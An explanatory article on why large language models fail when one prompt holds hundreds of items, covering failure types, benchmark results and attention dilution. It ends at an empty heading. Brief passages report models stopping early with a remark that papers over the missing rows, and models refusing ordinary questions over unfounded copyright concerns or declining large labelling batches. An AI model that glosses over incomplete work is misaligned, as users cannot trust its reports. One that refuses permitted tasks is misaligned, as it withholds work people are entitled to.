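# Instruction collapse in language models on very long prompts, and how far chunking with row-level checks repairs it

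## What happens when one prompt holds hundreds of items

Instruction collapse is a working label for a failure of large language models on very long prompts. Current models are nearly always right when asked whether a single review is positive or negative. In tests by Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, the models they kept for comparison judged 97.8% to 99.7% of clear-cut film reviews correctly, one at a time. Given a thousand reviews in one prompt, the same model may leave some out, drop the requested format, stop after a few dozen or write about something else.

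People send such prompts mainly to save money. Labelling 100,000 texts on four questions, with one text and one question per prompt, takes 400,000 calls to a model. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate that putting 25 texts and all four questions into each prompt cuts this to 4,000 calls and saves over 80% of the cost, because the instructions are sent once per batch instead of once per text. *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026) describes database systems that automatically pack many table rows into one call under a shared instruction, so a user can send a large batch without having written one.

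### Tokens, the context window and the running example

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both input and output. It has grown from 512 tokens in GPT to two million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026). This growth has made it possible to try putting a thousand reviews in one prompt.

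A prompt might contain 1,000 product reviews of 136 tokens each, the average item length in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, which mix short film reviews with whole news articles. The reviews follow a 150-token instruction to write one line per review with the review's number and the label "positive" or "negative", and nothing else. The instruction makes up about 0.1% of the 136,150-token prompt, compared with about half if there were only one review. The answer should have 1,000 lines, or about 8,000 tokens if each line takes eight. The prompt would not have fit in the 128,000-token window GPT-4o had in 2024, but it fits easily in the windows of many newer models.

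The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it takes in everything so far (the instruction, the reviews and the part of the answer already written) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. Write τ for the instruction, x₁ to xₙ for the rows and o₁ to o_T for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product over these steps:

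p(o | τ, x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(oₜ | τ, x₁, …, xₙ, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

In practice the software stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but each new token still depends on all the text before it. The answer ends when the model generates a special end marker, which is chosen like any other token and can come after line 1,000 or after line 40. Nothing outside the text counts the finished rows. To get line 412 right, the model has to work out from the text that line 411 came last, find review 412 among a thousand similar ones, and apply an instruction that is now about 139,000 tokens back.

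### How a batch goes wrong

Suppose reviews 411 to 414 are positive, negative, negative and positive. Each invented output below shows two lines of an answer that has gone wrong.

Rows can go missing. Here review 412 has no line:

```
411, positive
413, negative
```

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, found that models dropped whole records when asked to rearrange 48 of them into nested JSON, a common text format for structured data. The dropped records were mostly from the start of the input. In two follow-up tests, one model dropped records in the first fifth 4.3 times as often as the rest, and another did so 2.9 times as often, although the records were in random order.

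The reverse also happens: a row comes back twice, or the model adds one that never existed. The batch in this example ends at 1,000:

```
1000, negative
1001, positive
```

Experienced users write their prompts to guard against both missing and extra answers. The prompt for *UNICBench* (2026), a test of counting ability, includes an instruction to answer every question and the line "NEVER provide fewer or more answers than required."

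A more treacherous failure leaves every row in place and shifts the labels. Below, each review carries the label of the one before it:

```
412, positive
413, negative
```

The first line is wrong. The second is right by luck, since reviews 412 and 413 are both negative. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and in random order, labels shifted by one row are still correct about half the time, and the total number of positives hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar error. On their main task, the model Qwen3.5-9B preserved 92.6% of the values but attached only 83.5% to the right record. When it lost a whole record, it usually put another whole record in its place. It mostly confused records with similar addresses in the hierarchy and was not especially likely to confuse neighbours in the input, so a shift by one row is only the simplest form of a broader kind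 of error.

Broken format means that the answer may contain the right judgments in a form the next program cannot read:

```
411, positive
Review 412 - mostly negative, I would say
```

Early stopping is the loss of everything after some point, sometimes with a remark that papers over the gap:

```
40, negative
(The remaining reviews follow the same pattern.)
```

Chen and colleagues found that in 171 of 4,620 runs, the answer covered only the first few items. Almost all of these runs had 500 items or more. The model suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of the 171. GPT-5 Nano was the exception, indicating difficulty in 19 of its 28 cases.

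The model may also do a different task:

```
Customers are broadly satisfied with the products.
Several complain about slow delivery.
```

*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Havens and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in models given a question with an increasing number of retrieved documents. Beyond 16,000 tokens, DBRX often summarised the documents instead of answering. When asked for the top scorer of the 2014 World Cup, it described a table of goalscorers. Claude 3 Sonnet refused many questions because of unfounded copyright concerns. The study tested 2024 models on one question rather than many rows, but refusals have also occurred in batch labelling. Pipal and colleagues had to add a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the request) for GPT-5-nano because it sometimes treated large batches of tweets as outside its intended use.

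What remains is the plausible wrong label, in an answer that looks perfect:

```
413, positive
414, positive
```

When a model mislabels a review in a large batch, the batch may not be the cause, because the model also mislabels some reviews when it sees them alone. Only the increase over that baseline can be attributed to batching. Pipal and colleagues' results suggest that labeling errors can increase even when the output stays readable. In batches of 1,000 tweets, the Google and Alibaba models lost three to four percentage points of accuracy, yet unreadable output never exceeded 1.5% for any of them.

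Whether anyone notices a failure depends a lot on what the prompt asked for. In the running example, each line has a number. Pipal and colleagues asked for only a list of labels in the order of the tweets. In their default setting, Chen and colleagues asked for a single total with a short explanation.

| Failure | Number and label per row | Labels only, in order | One total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rows | visible as a gap | list too short, culprit unknown | silent |
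| Repeated or invented rows | visible | list too long, culprit unknown | silent |
| Labels shifted by one row | silent | silent if the length is right | almost no effect |
| Broken format | visible | visible | visible |
| Early stopping | visible | list too short | silent unless the model mentions it |
| Different task | visible | visible | visible if no total appears |
| Plausible wrong labels | silent | silent | silent |

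A fault is "visible" here if a simple program could detect it without reading the reviews, as row-level checks require. Without row numbers, one omitted label moves every later label up a place. If the model also invents a label further on, the list has the right length but a long stretch of wrong labels in the middle. Row numbers guard against this, provided the model keeps each number with its review.

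### Rows lost outside the model

Rows can also go missing for reasons unrelated to how the model follows instructions. Software may trim an input that exceeds the context window, so the model never receives the last reviews. *Weaver* (Khoja, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a system for answering questions about tables, splits large tables partly to prevent this. Other services reject an overlong prompt, which is easy to spot. Most callers also limit the length of the answer. Leng and colleagues set their limit at 1,024 tokens, which is ample for a short factual answer but only enough for 128 lines of the running example. Connections time out and servers fail. Content filters can also block a prompt before the model answers, as Google's did to a growing share of Leng and colleagues' prompts as the inputs got longer.

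Output with missing rows can look the same whether the model stopped early or the software cut its answer short. In *LLM Node occasionally skipping lines during processing*, a thread on a forum of the software company Palantir, the user Jacob_SE described a data pipeline in which a model handled most rows well but missed a few at random. The user suspected token limits, timeouts or a configuration mistake. The logs mostly showed "unknown error", and the failures continued after the context-limit problems had gone. It is unclear from the thread whether the model skipped those rows or never received them. A higher output limit will fix an answer that the software cut short, but it won't help if the model generated the end marker too early, for example at line 40.

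Researchers differ on which failures to count, which makes their failure rates hard to compare. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words throughout a meaningless text. He excluded in advance any task whose correct answer would exceed the output limit, and he also excluded requests that failed for technical reasons. What he calls a "collapse of the answer" is therefore an error by the model, which either skips, merges or adds lines so that later ones are out of position, or omits the end of the text. This happened in 995 of 2,958 requests, a share that reflects a small, older model and loads that he deliberately raised to the point of failure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) excludes problems that got no response but counts incomplete or malformed responses as answers.

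Chen and colleagues counted overlong inputs as failures and capped answers at 20,000 tokens. Their largest batches held 2,000 items, so the cap allowed ten tokens per item. It may have caused some of the unreadable answers in tasks that asked for a label on each item.

### Names for neighbouring effects

Researchers have no settled name for instruction collapse, and each existing term covers only part of it or something related. Chen and colleagues use "multi-instance processing" for the task of handling many items in one prompt and combining the results, whether or not anything goes wrong. "Batch prompting" is the usual name for putting many items in one prompt to save money.

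The term "context rot" comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report that tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. It concerns the length of the input, which can grow while the number of items stays the same. The title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) expresses the same idea, that a model can find the relevant passage in a long input and still do worse with it. Robinette and colleagues write of "long context instruction following", which relates more closely to instructions but does not require a batch of separate rows. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) lists a narrower defect, in which the output eventually violates an instruction that has "scrolled out of view" in the prompt.

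*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) has the name most similar to "instruction collapse" but studies a different problem, in which a model must follow many instructions in one answer, such as returning valid JSON, using at most 50 words and including three citations. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, the share that models followed fell from about 96% to between 20% and 60%. Part of that drop was unavoidable because some of the instructions contradict each other. The running example has one short instruction with no conflicts, which the model must apply a thousand times.

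## How reliability falls as the number of items grows

The most direct evidence on batch size comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave 16 models simple items in batches of 2 to 2,000. Success rates fell slightly between about 20 and 100 items, then steeply. At 2,000 items, every model failed more than 80% of the time. Part of the decline occurs because one mistake can make a whole batch fail, and larger batches offer more chances for mistakes. The rest comes from kinds of failure that are rare in small batches.

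### How the study worked

Chen and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2026 and published the results that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested nine models with freely downloadable weights, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and seven closed models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The eight tasks are easy. The model decides whether film reviews are positive, whether numbers are odd, which of four languages a paragraph is in, which newspaper section an article belongs to, or whether "apple" means the company or the fruit. It counts people's names in sentences, counts the word "women" in tweets, or solves short additions and subtractions. In the main experiment it then reports one number for the whole batch, such as the count of positive reviews or the sum of all the answers. A run succeeds only if that number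 is exactly right.

The researchers tested ten batch sizes: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The news task stopped at 200 because its articles are much longer than the other items. For each task and size, the researchers drew five random samples and gave the same samples to every model.

To rule out hard items as the cause of failure, they first gave the models up to 2,500 items per task, one at a time, and kept only those that every model in this comparison answered correctly. This removed between almost none and 12% of the items, depending on the task. They also dropped three other tasks and two other models that did too poorly on single items.

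The filter used only nine of the 16 models, so it is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The other seven, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were never tested on the items one at a time. Chen and colleagues assume that these seven would have done about as well, since the filter included smaller versions of several of them. That is plausible for tasks this easy. When a model miscounts a batch of these items, the cause is much more likely to be the batch than any one item in it.

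### A slight decline, then a steep one

In batches of fewer than 50 items, the average success rate stayed above 60% on every task except arithmetic. Every model's success rate dropped noticeably above 200 items. At 1,000 items, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 none reached 20%. Shuffling the items within a batch hardly changed the success rates.

Averaged over all tasks and batch sizes, GPT-5 succeeded in 81.8% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 37.7%. These averages overstate how reliable the models are on large batches, because seven of the ten sizes are 200 items or fewer.

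Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, succeeded much more often than non-reasoning models from the same families. Qwen3-Thinking succeeded in 69.4% of runs, compared with 37.9% for Qwen3-Instruct, a model of the same size. DeepSeek R1 succeeded in 67.5%, compared with 39.0% for DeepSeek V3. But the reasoning models' success rates also fell at 1,000 items.

In an earlier study, *Efficient Solutions For An Intriguing Failure of LLMs*, Hosseini, Castro and colleagues (2025) found that models such as Claude 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo performed poorly on long inputs in two similar tasks, sentiment analysis and news categorisation.

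### The arithmetic of getting every row right

A curve that declines slightly and then plunges looks like the record of a model that copes up to some limit and then breaks. It does not have to be. Suppose a model labels each row correctly with probability p, whatever the size of the batch, and that a mistake on one row makes a mistake on another no more likely. The chance that all n rows are right is then

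P(all right) = pⁿ

| Rows in the batch | 99% accuracy per row | 99.9% per row | 99.99% per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 2,000 | practically 0% | 14% | 82% |

The middle column closely resembles Chen and colleagues' results, with a slight decline up to 100 rows, a visible drop by 200, less than 40% at 1,000 and less than 20% at 2,000. Yet the hypothetical model behind that column makes one mistake per thousand rows, however many rows it is given. The study's batch sizes also at least double at each step, which makes the effect of a constant error rate look like a sudden drop.

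*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why models miscount records scattered through a text. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct count is (1 − γ)ᴺ. While Nγ is much smaller than 1, this is roughly 1 − Nγ, so the chance of a miscount grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. At 99.9% accuracy per row, the chance of a correct count falls by about two percentage points over 20 rows and about ten over 100.

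So "collapse" partly describes the scoring rule. Strict scoring counts a batch with 999 correct labels out of 1,000 as a failure, though a user would hardly say the model had collapsed. In Pipal and colleagues' batches of 1,000 tweets, some models lost three to four percentage points of accuracy. That adds 30 to 40 wrong labels per batch, which makes a perfect batch almost impossible. The labels would still be usable for a survey of public opinion, but probably not for a list of patients to call back.

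Strict scoring also lowers the results of much newer models on short questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on elementary problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They grouped the problems into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all 16 attempts correctly, with four attempts per variant. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but got all 16 right in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families.

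That is still better than the formula predicts. If errors were independent, a model with 96% to 98% accuracy would get all 16 right only 52% to 72% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes clustered on certain problems, especially visual ones, and many families had no errors. These were separate calls, not batches, but the same effect applies to batches. When errors cluster, more runs are perfect than the average accuracy would suggest, and the other runs contain more errors.

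### Why a correct total can hide wrong labels

The formula gives the chance that every row is right, but Chen and colleagues' main experiment scored only the total. In a count of positive reviews, one review wrongly called positive cancels another wrongly called negative. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the total is still right half the time with two mistakes and three times in eight with four.

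A total is noticeably easier to get right than a full set of labels, because opposite mistakes can cancel out. If a model labels 2,000 reviews, half of them positive, with 99.9% accuracy per row and counts perfectly, all the labels are right in 14% of batches, but the total is right in 31%. At 99% accuracy per row and 1,000 reviews, a batch contains about ten mistakes on average and is practically never perfect, but the total is still right 13% of the time.

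If wrong labels were the only cause, the model would have to mislabel about four rows in a batch of 2,000, still a small error rate of 0.2%, to push success on totals below 20%. But the model can also label every row correctly and then miscount, so the totals don't measure label accuracy. Mistakes often cancel out in yes-or-no judgments, but almost never in a sum of arithmetic answers, where two mistakes would have to be the same size to cancel.

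### Errors that come in bunches

To see where the failures came from, Chen and colleagues ran a second version in which the model had to give a numbered answer for every item before the total. They used only 12 of the 16 models, leaving out the most expensive ones. They took five samples from each model for each of 77 combinations of task and size, for a total of 4,620 runs.

For some models, errors were clustered within runs. If they had been independent and equally likely in batches of all sizes, they would have been spread thinly over many runs. Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 wrong items per failed run, Llama 3.3 averaged 54, DeepSeek R1 50 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 5.5.

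Grok 4 Fast's results differ greatly from what the simple formula predicts. The batches held about 358 items on average, and Chen and colleagues report that 22.4% of the model's runs contained at least one wrong item. (The true share may be 29%, because the figures for all 12 models are multiples of 0.2, which suggests they are average counts out of 77 runs, not percentages.) Either way, the model got between 7% and 10% of all items wrong. If those errors had been spread evenly and independently, at least three quarters of its runs would have contained an error, since even a batch of 20 usually would, but most of its runs had none.

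Two explanations fit, and both could be true at once. The model may make mistakes more often as the batch grows, or a single slip may make many later answers wrong. If the model skips review 300 in a batch of 1,000 and keeps numbering consecutively, the 700 later labels all shift by one row, and about half of them will be wrong. The study did not check how often such shifts happened. In either case, a user can't predict the errors in a large batch by scaling up the error rate from small ones.

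### What the failed runs looked like

Chen and colleagues sorted the failures in the numbered version into six types:

- *Key mistakes*: the item numbers in the answer do not run from 1 to n.
- *Individual mistakes*: at least one item has the wrong answer.
- *Aggregation mistakes*: every item is right but the total is wrong.
- *Combined mistakes*: both the items and the total contain errors.
- *Parsing errors*: a program cannot read the answer.
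- *Overlong inputs*: the batch does not fit in the context window.

Wrong answers appeared in batches as small as two. Above 100 items, combined mistakes became much more common and made up about 25% to 45% of failures. Overlong inputs appeared mainly above 200 items. Most were in the language task, because text in languages other than English usually takes more tokens.

Parsing errors also grew quickly above 200 items and "reach nearly 30% at 2,000 instances". It is unclear whether this is a share of all runs or of failed runs, but the difference is small at this size. If more than 80% of runs failed, as in the main experiment, 30% of failures is at least 24% of all runs. Either way, about a quarter of the largest batches or slightly more produced output that could not be parsed, even with up to three retries. Independent labelling errors cannot cause this, because an unreadable answer loses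 all its rows at once.

The key mistakes include 171 runs that covered only the first few items. These are 3.7% of all runs, but nearly all of them are among the 1,260 runs with 500 items or more, or roughly one in seven of those larger runs. Output from DeepSeek V3 and the two gpt-oss models included a warning in fewer than a fifth of the cases where items were left out, and output from most of the other models never did. A complete answer is not necessarily a correct one, since Qwen3-Instruct and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never left items out in this way but had the two lowest success rates in the main experiment.

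Aggregation mistakes don't affect the running example, because its user needs 1,000 labelled lines rather than a total, and an ordinary program can count the positive ones without error. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in more than 60% of runs in the main experiment, but fewer than 20% of its runs in the numbered version contained a wrong item. The gap suggests that many of this model's failures came from counting, although the two versions are not strictly comparable, since writing out each answer may itself help a model. The headline success rates therefore probably understate how well such a model would work for a user who needs only the labels.

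### The number of items and the length of the text

A batch of 1,000 reviews is also a very long prompt, so either the number of items or the amount of text could cause the failures. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by padding each item with filler, marked as irrelevant, that repeated sentences like "The grass is green" and "The sky is blue". This raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens without adding any work. They left out the odd-or-even task and stopped at 1,000 items.

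Padded and unpadded batches with the same number of items had broadly similar success rates, though the padded prompt was more than twice as long. Putting the filler before, after or in the middle of each item also made little difference.

They then compared how closely success tracked the number of items and the total length, adding batches made of the longest and the shortest real items to widen the range of lengths. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity falls or rises as another rises. A value of −1 means that success always falls as the other quantity rises, and 0 means no consistent trend. The correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for total length.

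The correlation between prompt length and success partly reflects the number of items, since prompts with more items are usually longer. When the researchers compared batches with equal numbers of items, the correlation shrank to between −0.05 and 0.12, and none of these values was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that length by itself explains little of the fall in these tests, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. The reported significance levels imply about 180 to 250 data points for each number of items, too few to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.12 to 0.15. There is no comparison of shorter and longer inputs at 2,000 items, where the models did worst. Clearly irrelevant filler is also easier to skip than a rambling review with its verdict in the middle. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test extremely long inputs, which might have shown a stronger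 effect. Other studies that vary length alone do find one.

Shan and colleagues varied both factors on a smaller scale, hiding 1 to 20 records in 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of unrelated text. They compared 12 pairs of open models, each with and without reasoning. In the shortest texts, at 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of models without reasoning fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Length can hardly have caused this drop in such short texts.

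Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, mostly because the models listed the records one by one before counting. But with reasoning on, longer texts did reduce accuracy. The small model Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly every time in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 43% of the time in one of 20,000. Shan and colleagues suggest that a longer text makes an error more likely at each step, and that this risk compounds with the number of steps.

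The two studies can be reconciled because their tasks differed. Shan and colleagues' models had to find the records in a mass of other text, which gets harder as the text grows. Chen and colleagues numbered every item and listed them one after another, so the models had little searching to do. The running example is closer to the second case, which suggests that the number of reviews is the main concern.

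### Counting and comparing with OOLONG

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) provides a second line of evidence with a benchmark called OOLONG. Its synthetic half, OOLONG-synth, resembles Chen and colleagues' experiment. The model receives one long input made of short texts from existing classification datasets, each with an added date and user number. It has to work out the labels itself to answer questions about the whole collection. Some questions are about simple counts, such as how many messages are spam, and others are about certain users or changes in the labels over time.

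Inputs range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Most of the texts in them are 45 to 90 tokens long, but film reviews are 376, so a 128,000-token input contains from a few hundred to nearly 3,000 texts. The scoring is more lenient than Chen and colleagues'. A count that is off by one earns 0.75 of a point, one that is off by five earns 0.24, and one that is off by ten earns 0.06. Answers that aren't counts must match exactly.

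Bertsch and colleagues have since added newer models. Scores on OOLONG-synth, out of 100, fall as the input grows:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

GPT-5.2 scores lower than the older GPT-5 on OOLONG mainly because it declines to answer more often. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Some other models ran out of tokens while reasoning and never gave an answer, as Gemini 3 Pro did on 45% of questions at 256,000 tokens. A low score on OOLONG can therefore come from wrong answers, refusals or missing answers, and these call for different repairs.

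Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether mislabelled items were lowering the scores. They gave four models the correct label beside each text, so the models only had to find the relevant items and count them. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. If small labelling errors accumulated as the arithmetic of strict scoring suggests, correct labels should have helped most where there were most items. On this benchmark, the main difficulty is keeping track of the items and combining them. This fits the aggregation mistakes in Chen and colleagues' runs, and it means that OOLONG scores are a poor guide to how accurate a plain list of labels would be.

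### Do newer models still fail?

The strongest models in Chen and colleagues' study are several generations old as of December 2026. No one appears to have repeated their experiment on the newest models, but OOLONG-synth has results for some models later than those in the study.

In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the whole input at once, and its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.60 at 40,000 and 0.48 at 320,000. With only 30 questions at each length, the exact figures are rough, but the trend is clear. The same model scored between 0.93 and 0.95 at every length on RULER, an older benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find or trace particular facts in a long text. It could evidently still find things in 320,000 tokens, but it became worse at taking account of everything in them.

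*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 OOLONG-synth examples of 128,000 tokens each. That is too few examples to distinguish its score from Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, 70% to 86%, inside a harness, which is software that lets the model search the input, run code or call further copies of itself. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) found a similar gain over a wider range of input lengths, with scores rising from 59% when the model read everything directly to 81% when it could delegate parts of the work.

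Pham and colleagues also wrote new tasks with strict scoring, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results without a harness varied widely. In one task, the model has to follow a chain of calculations through 320 shuffled records, of which it needs only eight. GPT-5.6 Sol got 94% of these problems completely right. In another, the model has to find exactly the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the others, which means considering nearly all the memos together. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time, while GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K2.6 never succeeded. The tasks differ in more than the number of relevant items, so the gap only suggests that reliability falls as that number grows. But newer models clearly still fail in this way.

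Results for later models still come mainly from retrieval tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. The test asks the model to find one passage among eight similar ones in a long text. Willison writes that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs.

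That may well be right for retrieval. The retrieval score is weaker evidence about processing a thousand reviews, because GPT-5.2 was also very strong on this family of tests and still did worse than its predecessor on OOLONG-synth. GPT-6 Astra may be much better at large batches than any model in Chen and colleagues' study, but a retrieval score can't establish that, since the model needs to find only one passage and can ignore the rest.

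## Why long inputs weaken instructions

In the running example, the instruction makes up 0.1% of the prompt, and 1,000 reviews separate it from the answer. The padding test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the number of reviews does more harm than the length of the text. But other researchers found large drops in accuracy when they lengthened prompts without giving the model more work. The usual explanation is attention dilution, in which each piece of text influences the model less as the total text grows.

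### Attention dilution

Almost all large language models use attention to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token it processes, the model computes a score for every earlier token. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. Because every token gets some weight, adding text leaves less for the text that was already there, if the scores stay the same.

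Suppose one instruction token outscores each of N other tokens by d. Its weight is then

w = 1 / (1 + N·e⁻ᵈ)

With d = 10, each competing token gets less than 0.005% of the instruction token's weight, but a million of them together get 45 times its weight.

| Other tokens (N) | Weight of the instruction token (d = 10) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

In the running example, the weight would be 0.99 with one review and 0.14 with a thousand.

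This can happen even when the other tokens' scores differ. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that if at least m other tokens score within Δ of the one that matters, that token's weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). Similar rows are likely to produce many tokens with close scores. When the model is labelling review 412, for example, the other 999 reviews look much like it.

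*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that for one token to keep half the attention, its attention score must exceed the others by about ln N, where N is the number of tokens. That lead is 6.9 for a thousand tokens, 11.5 for 100,000 and 13.8 for a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to the required lead, but if the lead stays fixed, the token's share of attention shrinks toward zero as the prompt grows.

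In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a one-layer model to copy the second-to-last token in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, its attention still peaked at the right position, but the peak was lower and accuracy had fallen from 100% to 83%. In a more realistic setting, *LaPA²* (2025) reports that attention to a fixed-length opening passage falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text.

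In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues give the best evidence that dilution causes failures. They trained a small model of 0.6 billion parameters to pick the relevant document out of 256, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1% as the collection grew. With 10,000 documents from a web search dataset, the model chose the right one only 0.2% of the time.

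The researchers then sharpened the scores for larger collections and let some layers attend to only a few documents. Accuracy rose to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built on the same base, so countering dilution recovered much of what the model had lost. But the model was very small and was working far beyond its training length. It also had to find one document rather than apply an instruction to all of them.

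### What the formula leaves out

An instruction is more than one token. If K instruction tokens all have the same lead d, their combined weight is K/(K + N·e⁻ᵈ). With a thousand reviews, the 150 instruction tokens in the running example would together receive 96% of the attention if d were 10, and 14% if d were 5. The result depends heavily on d, which outsiders cannot measure in a closed model.

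Real models also have many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own scores. One head can put most of its weight on the instruction while another puts most of its weight on the current review. Some models also adjust for length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If this makes the lead equal to ln N, the weight in the sketch stays at one half at any length. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor is too crude because heads need different amounts of sharpening.

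Many models also put a lot of attention on the first token, which carries little information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that losing a fixed share of attention this way does more harm in a longer text, where the rest is split among more tokens.

An instruction can also influence the answer indirectly. The model's internal representation of a review may already reflect the instruction, and later tokens can pick this up without attending to the instruction itself. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how much of a prompt's influence remains through both routes. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text, and compared the models' internal states as the text went on. Each doubling of the text's length removed about a third of the difference between those states.

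The texts in this experiment were at most about 2,000 tokens long, and a weaker trace of an instruction does not necessarily mean that the model fails to follow it. Xiang also found that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of a prompt's influence. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for spans of 5 to 100 tokens, where falling average attention accompanies retrieval failures but does not cause them. Dilution tends to weaken instructions in long prompts, but the formula can't predict the length at which a particular model will drop one.

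### Adding blank text

Du, Tian and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant material between the information needed to solve each one and its question. The problems covered school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding up three numbers from a list of 50 (VarSum).

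They also asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays. Its accuracy in answering the problems still fell by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Llama's accuracy on VarSum still fell by 48 percentage points, and that of Mistral 7B on GSM8K by 30. They then masked the inserted tokens completely, so that the models could attend only to the problem and the question. Accuracy fell again:

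| Task | Llama, no insertion | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no insertion | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Attention dilution cannot explain these drops, because masked tokens get no weight and so leave N in the formula unchanged. The distance between the problem and the question did change. Du and colleagues suggest that models handle large distances worse because they see some positions more often than others during training.

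Blank spaces hurt the larger closed models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored 100% on VarSum at every length, and their scores on the other tasks changed by anywhere from a loss of 11 points to a gain of almost 9. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its results are hard to rely on because the paper gives identical figures for Claude on two tasks and is inconsistent about which version it tested.

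Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most four points on two question-answering tasks, where it had less lost accuracy to recover.

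Recitation works because most of the long prompt is irrelevant. In a batch of reviews, however, every review matters, so reciting them all would produce another long prompt. Reciting and labelling a few at a time would amount to chunking.

### Context rot

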